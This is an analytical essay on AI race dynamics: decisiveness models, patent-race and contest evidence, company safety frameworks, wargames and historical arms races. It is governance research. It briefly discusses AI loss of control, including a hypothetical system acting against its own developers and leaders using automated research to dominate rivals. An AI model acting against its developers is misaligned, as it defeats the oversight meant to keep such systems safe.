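The claim depends on full awareness leading to restraint. Aschenbrenner is an obvious counterexample, as is the government in Katzke and Futerman's example, which builds superintelligence despite seeing a 10% chance of disaster. Even a government that would prefer mutual restraint might race if it thought its rival saw AI's power but not its dangers. Governments also don't always learn about the power before the dangers. Fears of human extinction helped to bring about Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, when official interest in superintelligence was still limited.

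Officials who already want to race may persuade themselves that AI is safe, so finding that those who consider it powerful and safe are the keenest to race would not show that their beliefs made them keen. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving similar groups of officials different briefings about the same rival. One group would read only about the rival's position, a second would also read about the military power of advanced AI, and a third would read about all this and the risk of losing control. If knowing about the power but not the risk is the worst case, the second group should choose the fastest and least cautious policy. Varying the rival's distance from three months to eighteen would also show whether position or stakes had more effect.

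The RAND exercises run by Predd and colleagues give this view a little support, since participants who expected an advantage for the first developer wanted a more aggressive response. But the exercises don't show whether learning more about the danger would have changed their minds.

There is some historical reason to doubt this view. Nathan Sears (2023) studied how great powers responded to possible threats to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer. He found that they tended to fail when concern for national security outweighed concern for humanity. After 1945, for example, American leaders recognised the danger of atomic weapons and proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the plan failed and the superpowers built huge arsenals. Governments did much better at protecting the ozone layer, perhaps because none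 of them expected to gain military power by damaging it.

Roussel and colleagues see signs that fear of losing control of AI is growing. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and 43% of respondents to a YouGov poll that year were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. In later polling, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it had been shown to be safe and controllable. These figures cover voters and researchers, but the beliefs of leaders, which may differ, matter more in the model.

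### Whether to alert governments

People who worry about partial awareness disagree about whether to draw governments' attention to advanced AI. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some safety advocates preferred not to, because an interested government might invest in the technology and bring the danger closer. ChatGPT then set off a commercial race anyway. One advocate who had been slightly against talking to governments came to consider it among the best remaining options, and wanted officials to be ready to act within weeks if an AI system did something frightening.

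Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, went further in a 2023 article for *Time*. He called for an international moratorium and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think such enforcement would probably be unnecessary if political leaders understood how dangerous a race would be.

Other advocates are torn about government control of AI development. It would mean fewer projects, and so fewer chances for a reckless one to cause a disaster, and governments may be more patient than companies. But it could also turn a race between companies into a race between states with a long history of distrust, and a handful of officials could end up controlling the most powerful systems.

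Telling governments only about the danger is difficult, because a warning that AI could overpower humanity is also a claim that AI will be very powerful. Katzke and Futerman embrace this and make their case for restraint in terms of national security. But officials could accept the part about military power and reject the rest, which would leave them with a reason to race. They might decide, for instance, that their data centres are well protected or that China would never go to war over AI.

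Much may also depend on how officials interpret the first serious AI accident. They might see AI itself as the threat if a system acted against its own developers, but decide they needed more powerful AI for defense if they blamed terrorists or China. Advocates who expect such an accident therefore have a reason to explain loss of control beforehand, while officials are still forming their views.

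The right choice probably depends on what a government already believes. If it still sees AI as an ordinary industry, a warning could push it into the most dangerous stage. But if its president already says that whoever wins AI wins, keeping quiet about how powerful AI is would achieve little. Good evidence about the risk of losing control of AI could do more to slow that government down than another estimate of China's position.

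## How much a small lead decides the race

The four views rest partly on different beliefs about decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If a developer three months ahead is almost certain to win, a rival that discovers how close the race is has good reason to drop a safety test. If either side could still win by luck, dropping the test improves the rival's chances only a little. The effect of better information on safety therefore depends on how decisive a small lead is.

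### A race with room for luck

The better performer always wins in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023; in print 2024) gives the weaker performer a chance of winning.

Two states compete under the same rules as before, with µ again the maximum capability. If their performance levels (capability minus safety level) are a and b, the first wins with probability

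exp(m × a) / (exp(m × a) + exp(m × b))

where m is decisiveness and exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. Only the difference between a and b matters. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit, the model turns into the 2013 one.

Suppose again that full precautions would slow a state by six months, so a three-month lead is a difference of 0.5. If both states are equally careful, the leader wins 62% of the time when m is 1, 95% when it is 6, and more than 99% when it is 10.

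Uncertainty about who will win is separate from uncertainty about capabilities, because two states can know exactly how capable they both are and still not know which will make the crucial discovery first.

### Two effects of seeing a rival

As in the 2013 model, seeing a rival's capability makes a leader more careful if the rival is far behind and less careful if it is close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the average danger under private and public information at different levels of decisiveness (m), with enmity set at 0.9 and µ at 1.44. Private information was more dangerous until m reached about 6, and public information was more dangerous above that. As in the 2013 model, states that didn't know even their own capability were always at least as safe as states with private information. When m was close to 0, no state cut safety under any of the three conditions, because doing so would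 hardly have helped.

The switch happens because a fall in decisiveness changes the behaviour of close rivals much more when they can see each other. When two states are level, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a state's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points if m is 20, but by only half a point if m is 2. The model's equations imply that level rivals who can see each other will choose a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.9, that level is 0.11 when m is 20 and 0.37 when m is 6, and both rivals take full precautions once m falls to about 2.2.

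A state with private information does not know whether its rival is close. Many of the rivals it might face would be too far ahead or behind for a small cut in safety to matter, even in a decisive race, so its choice changes more slowly as decisiveness falls. States with low capability also keep cutting safety because they suspect they are behind, and these careless states win more often as luck becomes more important. For both reasons, risk falls more slowly under private information than under public information, and it is higher under private information when m is below about 6.

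The next table shows the risk of disaster when the states can see each other. I calculated it from the model's equations, again with an enmity of 0.9 and six months for full precautions.

| Decisiveness (m) | Level rivals | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 63% | 46% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 54% | 4% |
| No limit (the 2013 model) | 100% | 44% | 0% |

Even at the switching point, a race between evenly matched rivals is very dangerous. Public information is no worse on average at that point because it also reassures states that are far apart in capability. The average is therefore little reassurance to a forecaster who already suspects that two rivals are evenly matched.

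Roussel and colleagues use a similar formula in their model of superintelligence, with technological uncertainty in place of decisiveness. The boost a state gets from racing while its rival pauses equals the safety it gives up divided by the uncertainty, so doubling the uncertainty halves the boost.

### How general the switching point is

For a given m, the chance of winning depends on the size of the lead relative to the time full precautions take. If they take six months, an m of 6 describes a very predictable race, because a three-month lead wins 95% of the time. If they took only two months, a one-month lead would give the same chance.

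The figure of 6 also comes from a single choice of enmity and µ, which Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted. With those values, the 2013 model's formulas give a risk of about 49.5% under both private and public information when decisiveness is unlimited. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 4, public information is nearly three times as dangerous as private information in that limit, so the switch would probably come at a different level of decisiveness.

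There also seems to be a misprint in their condition for public information to be riskier in the limiting case. With η for enmity, the published article gives it as

µ > ((η + 1)³ + η²) / (3η)

and the draft of August 2023 has the same cube. The 2013 formulas instead give

µ > ((η + 1)² + η²) / (3η)

as long as µ is at least η + 1. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and µ is 2, the risk is about 19% under private information and 23% under public information. The version with the square correctly puts the threshold at 1.67, while the version with the cube puts it at 2.42 and so implies that private information is riskier.

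When enmity is above about 0.62, the threshold is in the range where µ is less than η + 1, and a different formula applies. At an enmity of 0.9, that formula gives a threshold of almost exactly 1.44, the value in the plotted case. The cube would give 2.84, which conflicts with the article's graph, so the error is probably in the printed formula, not the simulations.

Lower enmity makes a close race safer, but less so when a small lead is enough to win. If enmity falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the risk between evenly matched rivals falls from 63% to 33% when m is 6, but only from 89% to 80% when m is 20. Companies may therefore be safer than hostile states when the race is unpredictable, but almost as dangerous when the slightest lead wins.

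Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. The risk was higher in these races under all three information conditions, because each state benefited less from its own precautions and so took fewer. This version may fit AI better, since a company can release a dangerous model without leading the race.

In the main model, both states know how decisive the race is. But a real state might cut safety because it thinks its rival believes a small lead will be decisive, even if it doubts this itself. A forecast that the first country to automate AI research will dominate the others could therefore do harm even if it gives no information about who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about fast, certain progress could increase the danger in this way. In an EA Forum summary of their work, they also caution against relying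 too heavily on any one model, including their own.

Their historical examples add little support. One is the American build-up of long-range missiles that began in the late 1950s, but once both superpowers could make such missiles, they competed mostly to have more of them rather than to develop a technology first.

### When a laggard is more dangerous than an equal

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the risk shared by two bitter rivals can fall when the one behind catches up. In the race models discussed so far, by contrast, a close rival mostly increases the danger.

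The two states in the model can see each other's technical knowledge, which grows unpredictably over time. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The first state to succeed wins, but a disaster harms both.

In one of their examples, using the most powerful version available carries an 11% risk of disaster, while using a version one step below it carries a 1% risk. A laggard at the first step must accept the 11% risk to compete immediately. Once it reaches the second step, it can use technology of the same power at a 1% risk. Waiting also becomes more attractive, because the laggard is now as likely as its rival to reach the safe, fully mastered version first.

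The laggard gambles only if it badly wants to stop its rival from winning and its weaker technology has a reasonable chance of success. Otherwise it waits. In that case, catching up increases the risk because it gives the laggard a reason to join the race.

The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives a similar result when decisiveness is low. When m is 2, evenly matched rivals take full precautions, but a state three months behind cuts its safety level to about 0.85. It still wins a third of the time, so the risk is the 5% shown in the table. In both models, the laggard takes risks because luck gives it a chance of winning. When m is 6 or more, the danger from this is much smaller than the danger from a close race.

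News of a large gap can therefore be dangerous if it reaches a hostile laggard that is still capable enough to gamble. But Stafford and colleagues assume that both states always know where they stand, so their model doesn't show whether hiding the gap would make the laggard safer. The kind of information also matters. A laggard with no hope of winning might give up after seeing an estimate of the leader's position, but stolen technical details could make it capable enough to gamble.

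### How decisive an AI lead might be

None of these models includes an estimate of m for AI. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, an earlier draft of the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues, suggests that the value of m depends on what progress requires. If developers can reach transformative AI by adding computing power to known methods, the current leader will probably stay ahead, so the race is decisive. If they still have to search a wide range of ideas for the right algorithm, a developer that is behind could find it first.

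Automating AI research could make a small lead more decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes why some people expect one country to dominate. They argue that once AI can do all the work of AI research, the speed of progress will depend on the quality of the AI doing it. The first developer to reach that point would have the best AI researcher, and could use it to build an even better one before anyone else catches up. In some economic models, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, automated research could compress many years of progress into months.

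There is now evidence of the first part of this process. Anthropic gave METR (formerly ARC Evals) unusual access to its internal data for an assessment published in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the public report omits its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

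The finding compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't show that the company is increasing its lead over its rivals. If a rival three months behind gets the same doubling of speed three months later, it will still be three months behind, but those three months will now contain six months of progress at the old pace. If both companies eventually work ten times faster, the gap will contain two and a half years of progress at the old pace. An estimate that gives the gap only in months would not show this change.

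Whether a three-month lead would be decisive depends partly on what the leader could do in that time. Even a short lead would be enough if the leader could use it to stop its rivals permanently, but it would matter much less if the leader could only produce better software until they caught up. *Against racing to AGI* points out that AI far superior to today's might not be far superior to a rival's AI that is three months behind.

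### Copying and slow adoption

Several features of AI make a lead hard to keep. *Against racing to AGI* argues that diminishing returns to computing power and data make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. Distillation and theft make catching up easier still. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. This weakens the argument that expensive data centres and controls on chip exports will turn a temporary American lead into a permanent one.

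Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how far a developer can fall behind, because a competent team can start from the best of them. This only helps while companies keep releasing such models, and it offers no way to overtake a leader that doesn't release its best models.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that copying closes a fixed share of the gap between leader and follower each month, on top of the follower's own research. In a simplified version, the leader makes one unit of progress a month, the follower makes 0.7 units through its own research, and copying closes a tenth of the gap. The gap settles at three units, because a tenth of three is 0.3, which makes up the follower's monthly shortfall. If copying closed only a twentieth of the gap each month, the gap would settle at six units.

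But the outcome of the race can be just as predictable with copying. In this example, the follower always stays close but never gets ahead, because there is nothing left to copy once the gap has closed. If the first to reach some level of AI wins everything, the leader will win every time. Copying would add to the danger in the 2013 model, where a small lead leaves little time for safety. Copying reduces the pressure to race mainly when the follower can still get most of the benefits a few months later, because it then loses less by coming second.

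The order among AI companies has been less stable than the example implies. Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times. At those rates, the faster-growing company would overtake a rival with three times its revenue in about a year. Revenue is an imperfect measure of who has the best AI, but it pays for computing power, so an early leader with slower growth could lose its research advantage too.

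Slow adoption also reduces the value of inventing something first. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that the first gains will go to the businesses that adopt AI and learn to use it soonest, and that the benefits will spread more widely as costs fall. A country a few months behind in developing models could therefore gain more than the leader if its companies and armed forces used AI better.

AI research is an important exception, because a developer can use a new model in its own laboratories before selling it. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic already does this. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would do little to stop a leader from using its AI to build the next model, though it could delay the leader's economic or military gains.

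The evidence so far does not show that a three-month lead decides the race. Followers can copy the leader, and the order among companies can change. But progress is getting faster, so a lead may become more decisive as AI does more of the research. If that happens, a public ranking that is safe now could become dangerous, because developers would have more reason to cut back on safety for a small advantage.

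### What to measure

Forecasters could estimate decisiveness directly by recording which developer was ahead before each important milestone and which reached it first. They would need to choose the milestones in advance, such as the first model to complete a month-long research project without help, and estimate each developer's lead at a fixed time before the milestone was reached. If developers with a three-month lead got there first 75% of the time, m would be about 2.2 in the running example, where full precautions take six months. At 95%, m would be close to 6.

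To estimate how much a small lead matters, forecasters would need access to unreleased models and some measure of how much safety work each developer had done. Otherwise they might blame bad luck when a leader lost because it was careful. They would also have few races to study, and results from before AI automated much of the research might not apply afterwards.

Another measure worth tracking is what *Agreements Have a Clock* calls catch-up time, the number of months the leader could stop completely and still remain ahead. In the simplified example, it is about 3.6 months. If both sides doubled their research speed, the gap in capability would eventually double, but catch-up time would stay the same because the follower would also close the gap faster. If only the leader doubled its speed, catch-up time would eventually rise to about 10.5 months.

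METR could help distinguish these cases by repeating its Anthropic assessment at companies that are behind. If their research is accelerating just as much, the leader's advantage may be no more secure than before. If the leader is accelerating much faster and its rivals can no longer keep up by copying, a decisive lead is more likely. Governments would still need to know whether that lead could give the leader lasting power over the others, which no measure of research speed can show.

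## What competitors do when they can see each other's progress

A developer that can see its rival's progress may change how hard it works and how careful it is. Economists have modeled patent races, in which firms compete to be first to an invention and the loser gets little or nothing. In most of these models, rivals work hardest when they are level, and a firm that sees it is far behind slows down or quits. If AI developers behaved the same way, a forecast showing a small gap would speed up a race, and one showing a large gap would slow it.

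### Why followers give up

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes two firms that must each complete the same number of steps to win a patent. In each period, a firm can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It sees what its rival did only after the period ends.

Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 15. When the leading firm has three steps left, the model predicts this behaviour:

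| Gap | Leader | Follower | Average steps per period, both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takes two steps | Takes two steps | 4 |
| One step | Takes two steps 57% of the time, otherwise one | Quits 89% of the time, otherwise takes two steps | 1.8 |
| Two or more steps | Takes one step | Quits | 1 |

When the firms are level, each spends 30 for an even chance at the patent, so each expects a profit of 20. A firm that is one step ahead expects a profit of about 79. Its follower can catch up only by taking two steps in a period when the leader takes one, and the leader takes two often enough that trying is barely worthwhile. A follower two steps behind cannot catch up in a single period, so it quits and the leader finishes at the cheaper pace.

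The follower's only chance comes from the delay before the leader sees what it is doing. If that delay were halved, the follower would quit when it was half as far behind, and with no delay it would quit if it were behind at all. Faster intelligence therefore makes this race less intense unless the firms are exactly level. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race is also most dangerous when rivals are level, but a runner-up that is only slightly behind remains a threat and forces the leader to cut safety.

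A follower has more reason to continue if luck could put it ahead. In another version of the patent race, firms must make a preliminary discovery before they can work on the final product. The less experienced firm may make that discovery first and become the favourite, so it sometimes stays in the race. An AI developer hoping for a better algorithm is in a similar position. Followers in these models quit only because the firms would lose money if both kept going to the end, so a company whose investors will fund a long race, or a government that doesn't need a profit, might carry on.

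Beliefs about the value of the prize matter too. If the patent in the example were worth 200 instead of 100, level rivals would start competing at full effort twelve steps from the finish instead of six. A forecast that AI will be more valuable than people thought could intensify a close race in the same way, even if it gave no information about who was ahead. In the model, such a forecast would make no difference once one firm was two steps ahead.

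Other models mostly agree that firms work harder when a race is close. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found that both firms work harder once the follower catches up. But *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) points to an exception, a model by Johannes Hörner in which firms invest most when they are far ahead and want to make their lead last, or far enough behind to fear that they will never catch up.

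Laboratory evidence gives some support to the usual pattern. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired people at random and had them invest in research in a series of simulated patent races. Some pairs started level and others started with one player ahead. Average effort was highest when the players were tied. The players had complete information throughout, so the experiment shows how people respond to a gap they can see, but not whether they would have worked less if they couldn't see it.

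### When a rival's success is encouraging

A rival's progress also shows that something is possible. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a new way of training AI can work and that, if it can, a year of full effort has a 50% chance of success. After a year of failure, the company should lower its estimate that the method can work from 50% to 33%. If it learned that an equally hard-working rival had failed too, it should lower the estimate to 20%. If the rival had succeeded instead, the company would know that the method worked and that it was behind.

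Bimpikis and colleagues call these the encouragement effect and the competition effect. They study a two-stage contest in which nobody knows at the start whether anyone can complete the first stage. The organiser sees who has completed it and decides when to tell the other competitor.

If the organiser announces progress immediately, the competitors soon see that neither has made any, and both may give up on a goal they could have reached. If it announces nothing until the end, they keep trying for longer and one is more likely to finish. Yet a competitor may then quit without knowing that the other has already completed the first stage, which delays the final result.

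The best policy they examine is often a compromise, in which the organiser stays silent until a set date and then reports any progress. If the final prize is large enough to keep the laggard interested, this policy always works better than immediate announcements for the same expected spending on prizes. It also beats complete silence if the goal looked unlikely at the start and the second stage takes much longer than the first. *Dynamic Development Contests* recommends another compromise for an organiser that cannot afford large enough rewards. Whenever the state of the competition changes, the organiser should reveal it with a probability that never falls as the contest goes on.

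These organisers want an invention as soon as possible, while someone worried about AI safety may want developers to take longer and could apply the same results in reverse. Publishing failures might discourage others from trying the same approach, and keeping quiet about a success might stop them from copying it. General secrecy would hide dead ends as well as successes, so each company might spend years on research that its rivals had already abandoned.

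The encouragement effect is probably stronger for particular methods than for advanced AI as a whole. Leading companies already believe they can build much more capable systems, so another forecast to that effect may not change their plans. But OpenAI's reaction to the Navier–Stokes rumours looks like encouragement, because the rumours suggested that a solution was within reach without revealing it.

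### Public leaderboards and effort

On Kaggle, a website for prediction contests, teams compete for money by submitting computer-generated predictions, such as which species of plankton appears in a photograph. A public leaderboard shows how everyone is doing. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied 57 of these contests, which had an average of 894 teams and prizes of $1,000 to $500,000.

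All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall estimated how contestants decided when to quit and used the results to simulate the same contests without one. In the simulations, contestants made 21% fewer submissions and the best score was 1.7% lower. Without a leaderboard, strong contestants may stop after a good score because they don't know that someone else has a better one, while weak contestants may keep working because they don't know that their chances are hopeless. But the estimate for weaker contestants was uncertain and could be consistent with no effect.

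The effect also varied between contests, and in about a fifth of them the leaderboard lowered the best score. It increased submissions most when they were expensive relative to the prize or when strong contestants' scores varied widely. When scores vary widely, the leader changes more often, so being behind is less discouraging. A public ranking of AI developers might therefore increase effort more when decisiveness is low and a developer that is behind can still hope to win.

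To test the effect of seeing rivals' scores without relying on simulations, Lemus and Marshall randomly assigned 220 students to 44 ten-day contests, half of them with a leaderboard. Five students competed in each contest for a $50 gift card. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about eight in the others, and their best scores were higher. But students in the contests without a leaderboard could not see their own scores either, so some of the difference may have come from that.

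AI developers already have something like a leaderboard, because they can test each other's released models. A forecast would add the most information if it covered unreleased models or how fast a rival was improving. The Kaggle results suggest that this information could encourage strong developers to put in more effort and persuade weak ones to leave the race. They don't show whether the strong developers would be less careful.

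### Visible rank and risk

Weightlifting competitions show more clearly how rank affects risk-taking. Each athlete gets three attempts at each of two kinds of lift, and the final score is the sum of the heaviest successful lift of each kind. Athletes announce a weight before each attempt. A heavier weight would add more to the score, but the attempt is more likely to fail, so the announced weight shows how much risk the athlete is taking.

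Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analysed the attempts of 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Athletes took more risk as their rank dropped from first to sixth, which added 1.8 kilograms to the weight they announced, about half the average increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place, risk declined, and athletes below 17th took about as much as the leader.

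This pattern resembles Stafford and colleagues' result that a laggard gambles only if it has a reasonable chance of success. The pattern also suggests that the most reckless AI developer may be several places behind the leader, so a forecast covering only the top two companies could miss that developer.

Athletes were at least 10% more likely to complete a lift of a given weight when they were in sixth place than when they were in first. Genakos and Pagliero think the pressure of leading is a likely explanation, since failures were also more common when competitions were closer or more prestigious. AI companies are large organisations and may handle pressure differently from athletes, but a leading company that deliberately takes fewer risks could still make more mistakes.

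Weightlifters always know their rank, so the data show how they respond to different ranks but not how they would behave if they didn't know their rank. A lifter who knew only their own lifts might take more risk for fear of being behind, or less because they thought they were winning.

The Kaggle results concern effort and the weightlifting results concern risk, but both kinds of contest have much lower stakes than an AI race. A failed lift hurts only the athlete who tried it, so athletes needn't worry that a desperate competitor will ruin everyone. A Kaggle contestant who gives up can enter another contest, but a government that expected a rival's victory to end its independence would lose far more by quitting, so it may keep racing when a firm seeking a patent would stop. A discouraged state could also turn to sabotage, an option these contestants don't have.

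The patent models and Kaggle contests are therefore a better guide to companies than to states. A company that falls behind can still make money from products that use a rival's model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* addresses the safety problem more directly, and the result in its title resembles the weightlifting result for athletes just behind the leader.

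### How AI companies respond to their rivals

Some AI companies have made their safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

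A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said more generally that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Companies often revise these policies, so the exact terms may change.

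OpenAI's condition for weakening its protections required a rival's release, so a forecast alone would not meet it. Anthropic's condition also covered a rival that was close to a dangerous capability, so a forecast could have met it. Both policies gave the rival's safeguards as much weight as its capability, so news that a careful competitor was three months behind would not justify weaker protections under either one.

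Anthropic reasoned that lowering its own safeguards would add little to a danger that a careless rival had already created. This makes sense if one unprotected system is enough to give every criminal the help they need. It is less convincing if each unsafe system brings a separate chance of disaster, as in the version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where the loser can also cause one. A false report that a rival had no safeguards could do particular harm, because one company might lower its safeguards in response and others might then lower theirs because of that real reduction. An independent assessment of rivals' safeguards could prevent this.

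In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage says that AI companies are already visibly cutting corners, and he expects the consequences to grow from flawed consumer products to catastrophic security failures as AI becomes more capable. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some models before release, compared with several months in the past. People involved blamed the pressure to stay ahead of competitors.

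Companies may also have shortened testing for reasons other than competition. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Companies also began releasing new models more often, and a small update may need less testing than a new system. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare releases that closely followed a rival's announcement with similar releases that did not. If companies tested for less time only after a rival's announcement, automation would be a poor explanation.

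Companies have also launched emergency efforts after a rival's release. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in December Google's management declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. *The New York Times* reported the following month that Google planned to reconsider how much risk it would accept in releasing AI, and to speed up reviews of whether its products were fair and ethical. ChatGPT's success seems to have made Google work faster and take less care.

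But Google already had a capable chatbot, which it had held back from the public. Google probably learned less from ChatGPT about OpenAI's technical position than about the stakes: how many people wanted such a product and how much its search business could lose.

Three years later, OpenAI was the company reacting to Google. In December 2025, after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI faced its own "code red". He wanted them to focus on improving ChatGPT, and he delayed work on advertising and on AI agents for shopping and health. The delayed projects were commercial, so although the episode clearly shows that OpenAI redirected effort, it is only weak evidence that the company did less safety work.

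Both companies reacted to products that their customers could use immediately. A forecast that a rival would have a better model in six months would not take away any customers by itself, so managers might find it easier to ignore. If they did act on it, they would have six months to respond instead of a few weeks. An early forecast could therefore start the race sooner but leave more time for testing.

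### Intelligence Rising

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising includes companies, governments and the possibility of a shared disaster. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. The teams choose policies and AI research projects, and can keep either secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, often by rolling dice. The game builds to radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

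*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. When all research was public, the simulated companies "almost always" tried to advance their technology as quickly as possible. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own research until late in the game.

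In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to delay. No team delayed because of an immediate safety concern. Players sometimes agreed to pause before anyone had reached that level, and those games often went better.

Secrecy did not make the games peaceful. Teams spied so often that a player could lose a long-held lead in the final turns when a rival stole its research. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, at least one team usually broke it in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also thought that building up armed forces could be less destabilising than building up cyber weapons, perhaps because armed forces are harder to build up in secret. These observations favour the view that uncertainty is the greater danger.

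Other games support the fear of preventive attack. In "quite a few", the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. It had learned about the leader's project either from published research or by spying, so secrecy gave the leader only partial protection. The facilitators became more worried about war as they ran more games, and came to think the two governments would need to promise each other that neither would lose its independence, whoever won.

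They also wanted governments to have better information about what AI companies were doing, but concluded that information would not be enough without different incentives. In the games, companies often understood the danger and continued anyway, so they would have learned little from a forecast that only repeated it.

All this is weak evidence about real companies and governments. The facilitators designed and ran the game, then wrote about what it showed. They had filled in their record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and for the rest they relied on memory and on reports they had written for some clients. They also shared their experiences with each other while the games were still running, so their three accounts are not independent.

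The game's rules made some of the results more likely. The designers made companies pull ahead unless governments acted early, and rewarded teams for meeting their own victory conditions. When an agreement was in force, a facilitator could ask each team privately whether it wanted to cheat, which may have prompted players who would not otherwise have considered it. Players also faced no real consequences for deploying an unsafe system in the last few minutes of play.

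The players were also unusual. Most were young, educated and relatively wealthy people from Europe or North America, and many worked on AI or were training to do so. They often had to play Chinese officials, whose real choices they might be unable to predict. The facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one.

The finding about public research has a more basic problem, because "almost always" comes without a count and no matched group of games kept research hidden. Future facilitators could randomly assign similar groups to play with all research either public or secret. They could then record how much each company spent on capabilities and on safety, and whether any government attacked.

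## What states did when they learned where their rivals stood

Governments have sometimes expanded a weapons programme because of a forecast about a rival, and later learned how far the rival had got. Three such cases are well documented: the British naval scare of 1909, the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany, and the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. Each time, the rival was further behind than the government had feared. If states respond to good news as readily as to bad, each government should have slowed down once it learned this.

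Only the bomb project was clearly a race to develop a technology first. Britain and Germany both already knew how to build battleships, and the superpowers soon competed mainly over how many missiles they had. The naval and missile cases are therefore better evidence about how much effort states put into competing than about how they treat safety.

### The naval scare of 1909

In 1908 Germany changed its naval law to start four large warships a year instead of three, while Britain cut its own programme to two. The new ships were dreadnoughts, a type Britain had introduced in 1906. Dreadnoughts made older battleships obsolete, so Britain's huge lead in older ships counted for much less.

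That October, the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that German shipyards had received contracts for two ships of the next year's programme about six months early. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, asked Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms company Vickers, to confirm this. When the shipyard in Danzig refused to let him in, he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work on a battleship had begun. He also reported that Krupp, which made Germany's heavy guns, was buying about as much nickel for half a year as all the main British arms companies together used in a year.

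The British had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts and similar ships by the spring of 1912. They then raised their forecast to 17, and possibly 21, against 18 of their own. Germany actually had 10, according to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*.

The reports were largely accurate. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early, and said he had done it to get a better price. But the British wrongly assumed that Germany would also finish the ships early. The head of British naval intelligence thought Germany could complete them in little more than two years, but German yards needed 36 to 40 months. Seligmann thinks British naval intelligence paid too much attention to Krupp's impressive gun factories and missed that late armour deliveries and the German navy's repeated design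 changes were causing delays.

A divided British cabinet agreed in February 1909 to order four ships at once and four more by April 1910 if German construction made them necessary. Reassuring news about German construction could therefore have kept the order at four. On 29 March the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told Parliament that Germany had promised no binding limit but had declared that it would not speed up, and would not have 13 ships until the end of 1912. He accepted this declaration as sincere. In July the government asked for the other four ships anyway, and the House of Commons approved them by 280 votes to 98.

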